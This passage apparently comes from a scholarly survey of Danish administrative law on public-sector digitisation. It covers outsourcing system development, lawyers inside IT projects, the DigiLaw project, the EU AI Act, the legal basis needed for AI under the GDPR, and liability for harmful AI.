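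Danish scholars have disagreed about where in this process public power lies. In 2016 Motzfeldt located the problem in the translation of rules into code, because the translation fixes how the rules will apply and may not rest on a thorough specification. Hansen replies that if the code follows a detailed specification exactly, it is the specification that fixes how the rules will apply. Niels Fenger, Emilie Loiborg and Jakob Klaris Søgaard compare the specification to an internal instruction on how officials should apply the law. Loiborg and Søgaard also compare it to a regulation when it governs citizens' legal position. These comparisons support the 2018 solution, in which the authority interprets the rules itself and may buy the coding.

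Hansen also sets out an argument that development involves no public power. An administrative decision concerns particular people and facts, neither of which exists during development, and the authority might never use the system. She considers this argument rather formalistic, since a highly automated system determines the outcome of many future cases. She nevertheless concludes that no general ban on outsourcing development applies. The Ombudsman had by then issued several opinions and general guidance on public IT without mentioning such a ban, and Hansen would treat development as a form of case preparation. This basis is more cautious than the claim that programming is public power, but it leads to much the same practical demands, because the authority must still vouch for the result.

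The 2018 solution assumes that the authority can finish interpreting the law before coding starts. But in agile development, a team builds and tests a system in short rounds and revises the specification as it goes. Hansen points out that more of the work may then count as exercising public power, because nobody can separate the legal part from the rest. She proposes that the authority join the development team and check each round before the next begins. This could give the authority better control than checking the finished system against a long specification, provided that its representatives know both the law and the technology.

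### Systems trained on data

The 2018 solution fits software with rules written by people. A supplier that trains a model on past cases does not translate an approved interpretation line by line, and if officials misapplied a rule in those cases, the model may reproduce the mistake. The choice of training cases can therefore have legal consequences, as can the score at which the system rejects an application or sends it to an official. The 2018 article does not discuss these choices, but its premises imply that the authority must make or approve them.

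Whether an authority can also meet the insight condition depends on what "insight" means. If the authority must be able to trace how the model reached each result, many complex models would fail, even with access to the supplier's files, because the supplier may be unable to trace it either. The article requires insight into the system's "functions" and a possibility of control, which allows a less demanding reading. An authority might satisfy that reading by examining the training data, testing the model on cases with known correct results, and keeping the right to change or stop it. However, the authority has to vouch for each decision, and a model's error rate in tests does not show whether a particular result was reached on lawful grounds.

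This makes the less demanding reading easier to defend when an official decides and the model only assists. Hansen took that view in 2021, arguing that using artificial intelligence for decision support did not change the assessment because the official kept a high degree of control. She also warned that a support system can restrict an official's judgement by showing only some of the facts. The authority would then need to show that its officials can see the rest of the case and sometimes depart from the model's suggestion.

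## Lawyers in IT projects, advice to lawmakers, and artificial intelligence

An authority can control a supplier's software only if someone on the project understands both the law and the technology. For Motzfeldt, that person is the development and operations lawyer (*udviklings- og driftsjurist*), who works inside the IT project and later with the running system. In her interview with Horten, she said that these lawyers take responsibility in advance for making the system lawful and sound. She does not think anyone can blame a highly trained data analyst or project manager for not knowing which impact assessment the law requires. The lawyer has to explain what to consider and check, in language that both the developers and the authority understand.

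The main reason to involve a lawyer before the system is built is that it can still be changed easily. Emilie Loiborg, one of Motzfeldt's co-authors, said in the same interview that many things are possible if the team plans for them. A lawyer who arrives later easily ends up having to say no. For example, a power-of-attorney function is just one more requirement in the specification at the start of a self-service project, but if it is added after the launch, the authority may have to pay the supplier to rebuild part of the system.

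Calling in a lawyer only if needed, as the Ministry of Taxation planned to do for EFI, is also risky because it depends on developers recognising legal questions. A developer who has never heard of the right to a hearing, for example, has no reason to ask about it.

### A textbook that follows the project

Motzfeldt, Jøren Ullits and Jens Kjellerup published the first edition of their textbook on this role in 2020. Loiborg joined them for the second, *Fra forvaltningsjurist til udviklings- og driftsjurist* ("From administrative lawyer to development and operations lawyer"), which the online law library Jurabibliotek dates to 9 February 2024. The book follows the phases of an IT project, because several sets of rules apply at once, whereas law books usually go through one or more statutes from beginning to end. They write from the viewpoint of the authority that first handles a case, rather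 than the court or appeals board that may review it.

When a project starts, the lawyer examines whether the authority has a legal basis for it and whether new legislation would help. The lawyer also clarifies who is responsible when several authorities share or connect their systems, and what a private company may do. During development, the lawyer deals with the good administration impact assessment and the rules on data protection, security and AI. The design must then allow for citizens' rights, such as the rights to guidance, representation and a hearing.

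Automating a rule takes more detailed work. The lawyer collects and classifies the legal sources, marks the types of information the rule depends on, and interprets the rule. Rules that call for discretion have their own chapter, partly because Danish law restricts an authority's freedom to replace an individual assessment with a fixed rule. For example, if a statute requires officials to consider an applicant's whole situation, a program that refused everyone with savings above 50,000 kroner could break the law, even if the limit gave a reasonable result in most cases.

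Before the launch, the authority has to test the system and prepare its staff, and afterwards it must supervise its own use and its suppliers. In their chapter for the Nordic Council of Ministers, Motzfeldt and Lindberg describe a weapons registration system that the Danish police needed to carry out an EU directive by December 2019. The system went into use on 17 January 2022, before the structured tests were complete or the necessary letters and forms were set up. In opinion FOB 2023-7, the Ombudsman criticised the authorities for starting too early and found it very regrettable that cases had taken unreasonably long. This opinion supports the duty to test more firmly than the 2022 opinions on the tax administration do. The case also suggests a limit to what a lawyer can achieve, since a warning about unfinished tests helps only if a manager is willing to delay a system that is already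 two years late.

The textbook also covers data ethics. Loiborg explains that a lawful project can still be a bad idea, for instance because of its carbon emissions or its effect on trust in the authority.

### How lawyers and developers work together

The other members of an IT project team may not listen to its lawyer. The research project "From Legal Clerk to Compliance Advisor", which Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen presented at the University of Groningen in 2021, addressed this problem. Authorities had found administrative law by design difficult to achieve, even though legal expertise was required. Researchers from the University of Southern Denmark and the University of Copenhagen studied how lawyers and digitisation professionals organised their collaboration and communicated. They proposed a more flexible model of collaboration and a way for lawyers to communicate that suits IT projects.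 Loiborg and Ullits described to Horten what this can mean in practice. She considers the lawyer's traditional long memo often unsuitable, and he thinks legal advice should follow an agile project as it changes.

Motzfeldt visited digitisation projects while working on the book. When she discussed specific cases with the people there, she found that they understood the legal requirements and "embraced" them. Her impression is encouraging, but it does not show that systems built with a lawyer on the team break the law less often. In Andersen and Røhl's interviews, officials tended to regard quality assurance as a matter for IT professionals, which points to a gap that such a lawyer could fill.

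Motzfeldt disagrees with those who say that regulation cannot keep up with technology. In her view, it is growing in places where lawyers are not used to looking. Lawyers in IT projects therefore need more than a legal database. They must also follow technical standards, guidance from the Agency for Digitisation and the European Data Protection Board, judgments of the EU Court of Justice, and sometimes statements by the Spanish or French data protection authority. This answers the objection that there are no rules, but a small municipality still has to find them and work out how they fit together.

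### The DigiLaw project

In 2020 Motzfeldt carried out a pilot project for the Nordic Council of Ministers on digitisation and Nordic law. It indicated that more research was needed on how rapid digitisation affects constitutional law, human rights and administrative law. The Council of Ministers then funded a larger project, DigiLaw, which she led from March 2022 to December 2023. Legal researchers from Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden took part, and the report appeared in 2024. Motzfeldt gave the researchers some essential themes but no strict questionnaire, so that they could find unexpected problems. This freedom makes the countries harder to compare, and the recommendations rest more on the researchers' judgement than on common measurements.

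One recommendation concerns regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where developers can try out new technology with a regulator's guidance. Because the AI Act would require countries to set them up, the researchers wanted a joint centre for sharing experience. They suggested the Norwegian Data Protection Authority as a partner because it already had considerable experience with a sandbox for responsible AI.

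The researchers also recommended more data sharing across borders, including larger databases for training AI in particular sectors. A small country may have too few cases from a minority group for a model to assess people in that group accurately, so records from neighbouring countries could reduce bias. The countries would first have to agree on terms and definitions, because "income" in one register may include benefits that another leaves out. But an error in shared data can affect decisions at many authorities, as the case of the Shared Economy Reporting System showed, and a larger database is a more attractive target for attackers. The researchers saw arguments for and against a proposed Nordic-Baltic council of data ethics and recommended only a debate.

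Motzfeldt and Lindberg consider security the most urgent gap. Denmark built much of its digital infrastructure when the threat from cybercrime and cyberterror was very different. Authorities now depend on each other's systems, so a failure in one can stop work in another. Yet the national cybersecurity strategy did not include the municipalities, and supervision was divided among ministries. Motzfeldt and Lindberg doubt that EU rules are enough for highly digitised countries and propose additional Nordic-Baltic rules that would also bind private suppliers. They make a stronger case that Danish enforcement was fragmented than that the EU rules were too weak, because they do not go through the EU requirements to identify what is missing. Better supervision in Denmark might therefore solve some of the problem.

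The researchers noticed that courts played little part in overseeing digital administration, while the Nordic ombudsmen seemed to have taken the lead. They therefore recommended closer cooperation among the region's ombudsmen. This complicates Motzfeldt's explanation of the Danish Ombudsman's importance, because Sweden and Finland have administrative courts. Denmark's lack of them therefore cannot be the whole reason few of these disputes reach a judge.

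### Courts in Greenland and legislative reform

Motzfeldt has also advised the Danish parliament. On 17 February 2022 she gave its Greenland Committee three messages about digital courts. Her first message, in *Digitalisering af retsvæsenet i Norden* (Motzfeldt, 2022), was that the committee should distinguish internal case management from tools that outsiders use, such as portals and digital courtrooms. Both must support basic principles such as documentation and proper representation. Her second message was that digital courts depend on public infrastructure such as electronic signatures and official mailboxes. These should be easy and cheap to use, and a right to connect other systems to them would prevent dependence on one supplier.

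Her third message, marked with a question mark, was that Greenland and Denmark might face different security situations. She advised the committee to consider whether Danish systems would still be suitable in 10 to 15 years, and noted that other Nordic countries had made plans in case they had to restore their systems.

In the 2019 article *Towards a Legislative Reform in Denmark?*, Motzfeldt discussed new legislation and described how almost twenty years of digitisation had changed the authorities' working processes, organisation and contact with citizens. She cites the article in her 2024 lecture when discussing the development of administrative law in the 1970s.

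That July she had also taken part in a radio debate about how Udbetaling Danmark, the central benefits authority, used personal data (University of Copenhagen, *P1 Orientering*, 2019).

### The AI Act and existing Danish duties

Motzfeldt and Lindberg discussed the EU's AI Act after negotiators had reached agreement but before the final text was public. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It bans some uses, sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems, and requires authorities to tell people when they are communicating with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Motzfeldt and Lindberg expected the most important high-risk use in the Danish administration to be deciding who is entitled to public benefits and services. They also mentioned systems that allocate places in education, select job applicants or run critical infrastructure.

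Danish administrative law already imposes similar requirements, but on all public IT systems. In opinion FOB 2021-22, for example, the Ombudsman dealt with a data-driven tool that helps officials value used cars, which is not among the high-risk uses that Motzfeldt and Lindberg list. The authority had to map the appeals body's earlier decisions to determine which data to use and how much weight to give each variable.

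They warn that the AI Act could reduce protection for citizens by displacing the Danish duties for systems that are not high-risk. The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and its purpose is a common market with the same rules. They therefore think the EU Court of Justice may not let Denmark impose additional compliance requirements on AI systems.

The argument depends on what the Danish duties regulate. If they are requirements for AI products, a conflict is easy to imagine. But they can also be understood as rules on how an authority organises its own work, which apply equally to paper forms and machine-learning models. A supplier could then sell the same product throughout the EU, and a Danish authority would still have to check that its use was lawful. Motzfeldt and Lindberg suggest another way to avoid the conflict, by treating the norms of good administration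 as a code of conduct for the public sector. But the Commission's 2021 proposal only encouraged such codes, so this could make a binding duty voluntary.

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act, and critics pressed for a delay. The first supplementary bill before the Danish parliament, the Folketinget, was to take effect on 2 August 2025. It allowed for inspections, temporary bans and fines, but left the supervision of high-risk systems to a later law. The government planned to introduce that law in February 2026, according to its legislative programme.

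### When AI needs its own legal basis

The GDPR has been the more immediate obstacle for many Danish AI projects. An authority may process personal data when necessary for its public tasks, but those tasks must have a basis in law. Motzfeldt and Lindberg explain that the more intrusive the processing is, the clearer the law must be. Their example is Asta, a private company's tool for estimating newly unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a long time. Parliament had given a state agency a clear legal basis for a similar tool in 2019, but in 2022 the Data Protection Agency found that municipalities wanting to use Asta had no such basis.

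Motzfeldt and Lindberg report this decision without criticism and place it in a wider pattern. An authority needs only a budget to buy office software, but Danish ministries increasingly ask parliament to approve far-reaching projects. In 2021, for example, the tax authorities obtained statutory permission to combine data from other authorities and public sources to develop their systems. Motzfeldt and Lindberg see asking parliament as a way to give such projects democratic approval.

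Two other legal scholars, Küçüksu and Olsen, are much more critical of the agency in *AI i den offentlige sektor* (2026). They agree that the legal basis must be clear about which data an authority may use and for what purpose, citing a 2025 work by Motzfeldt and Næser, among others. But they find nothing in the EU Court's judgments about the technology an authority uses. They argue that the agency treats AI as especially intrusive in general, without examining what a particular system does. In a 2023 case from Copenhagen, the agency required a clearer legal basis for a model that would identify people in need of rehabilitation, although it did not find that the municipality would use irrelevant data.

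Küçüksu and Olsen describe the result as a "digital graveyard". Of 22 completed projects in a national programme to test AI in the public sector, only six went into use. Problems with data were the most common difficulty and legal uncertainty the second, so clearer law would not have brought all the others into use. The agency's general view also has some merit, because a model can produce inferences from data that no official would have made and that the citizen may be unable to foresee. Küçüksu and Olsen accept that AI can change the nature of the processing, but they object that an authority cannot tell from the agency's opinions which features of a system require a new statute.

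In January 2024, the agency also accepted that the municipality of Sønderborg could publish an AI model together with the data set behind it. According to Motzfeldt, when the agency addressed the legal basis for using language models in the public sector, it cited the 2020 edition of her textbook. She sees this as part of the same exchange between scholars and supervisory bodies as the Ombudsman's citations, but does not explain which statement the agency relied on or whether the book affected the outcome.

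### Danish legislation on AI in casework

Parliament can solve the problem one system at a time or with a general law. Küçüksu and Olsen prefer a framework law, partly because Norway and Finland have updated their general administrative legislation to deal with automated decisions. In February 2026 the Agency for Digitisation presented a draft of this kind, but the government had to abandon it when an election was called. The draft would have let authorities develop and use AI on personal data without a separate legal basis in each sector's legislation. DSAM, the Danish society of general practitioners, pointed out in its consultation response, *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov om udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), that the same provision would have to cover both routine administration and the analysis of sensitive health data.

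This breadth also makes a framework law hard to reconcile with the practice that Motzfeldt and Lindberg describe, because if parliament approves AI in general, it no longer considers each far-reaching project. A law for one sector is a compromise. For example, municipalities now have a legal basis for using AI in employment services. KL, their national association, lists profiling, case summaries and suggested measures among the permitted uses, but AI may not make the decisions. The rules thus cover the kind of task for which municipalities had wanted Asta, but other sectors must wait for their own legislation.

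### Responsibility when AI causes harm

A clear legal basis settles whether an authority may use AI, but not who is responsible when the system makes a mistake. *Fra Hammurabis lov til strukturudvalget for domstolene* (Motzfeldt and Waage, 2026) addresses this question. The article appeared in March 2026 in *AI og demokrati*, a special issue of Samfundsøkonomen. Frederik Waage is professor of constitutional law at the University of Southern Denmark. Motzfeldt wrote as professor and head of the law department at Ilisimatusarfik, the University of Greenland.

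They start from the Babylonian law of Hammurabi, under which a builder could be put to death if a badly built house collapsed and killed its owner. They argue that people still expect the state to hold careless builders responsible, and that a state loses legitimacy if it fails to do so. With AI, it is hard to identify who is responsible, because a court must establish why the system failed, which company in a long chain of suppliers was careless, and whether that carelessness caused the harm.

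An EU expert group described these difficulties in 2019. Motzfeldt and Waage disclose that one of them was a member, without saying which. They write that the group's work never led to general legislation on liability, and that the EU adopted the AI Act instead. They doubt that the Act's 113 articles, to be supplemented by thousands of pages of standards, will satisfy people's need for justice when faulty AI kills a patient or a passenger.

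Public administration has the same problem. Under the Danish Criminal Code, officials who are grossly or repeatedly negligent risk a fine or up to four months in prison, but this requires identifying the person at fault. A commission began investigating the tax administration, including EFI, in 2017. In 2025 it announced that its 85-chapter report would be published in 2026.

Motzfeldt and Waage suggest courts with technical expertise as an alternative to ever more detailed rules. Judges are trained to interpret law and rely on the parties or experts to explain the facts. Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court, founded in 1862, already combines legally trained judges with experts from business. It also has experience with interim injunctions, which could stop a harmful system while a case is in progress. Motzfeldt and Waage think the court is well suited to disputes about AI in the private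 sector.

Motzfeldt and Waage are less certain about public authorities. New administrative courts would know more about how authorities work, while the Maritime and Commercial Court knows more about the companies that build most public systems. Another option is to strengthen the Ombudsman or the national audit office. They call for a debate rather than choosing between these options, because a committee on the structure of the Danish courts, which first met in April 2025, has been asked to consider specialised courts and expert judges.

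Expert judges could certainly ask better questions about a failed system, but they would still need records of how it was built, which were missing for EFI. Documentation rules like those in the AI Act require such records in advance, which is partly why they are burdensome, and a specialised court would probably need those rules as much as an ordinary court does. It would also need enough cases, and few people in Denmark sue public authorities.
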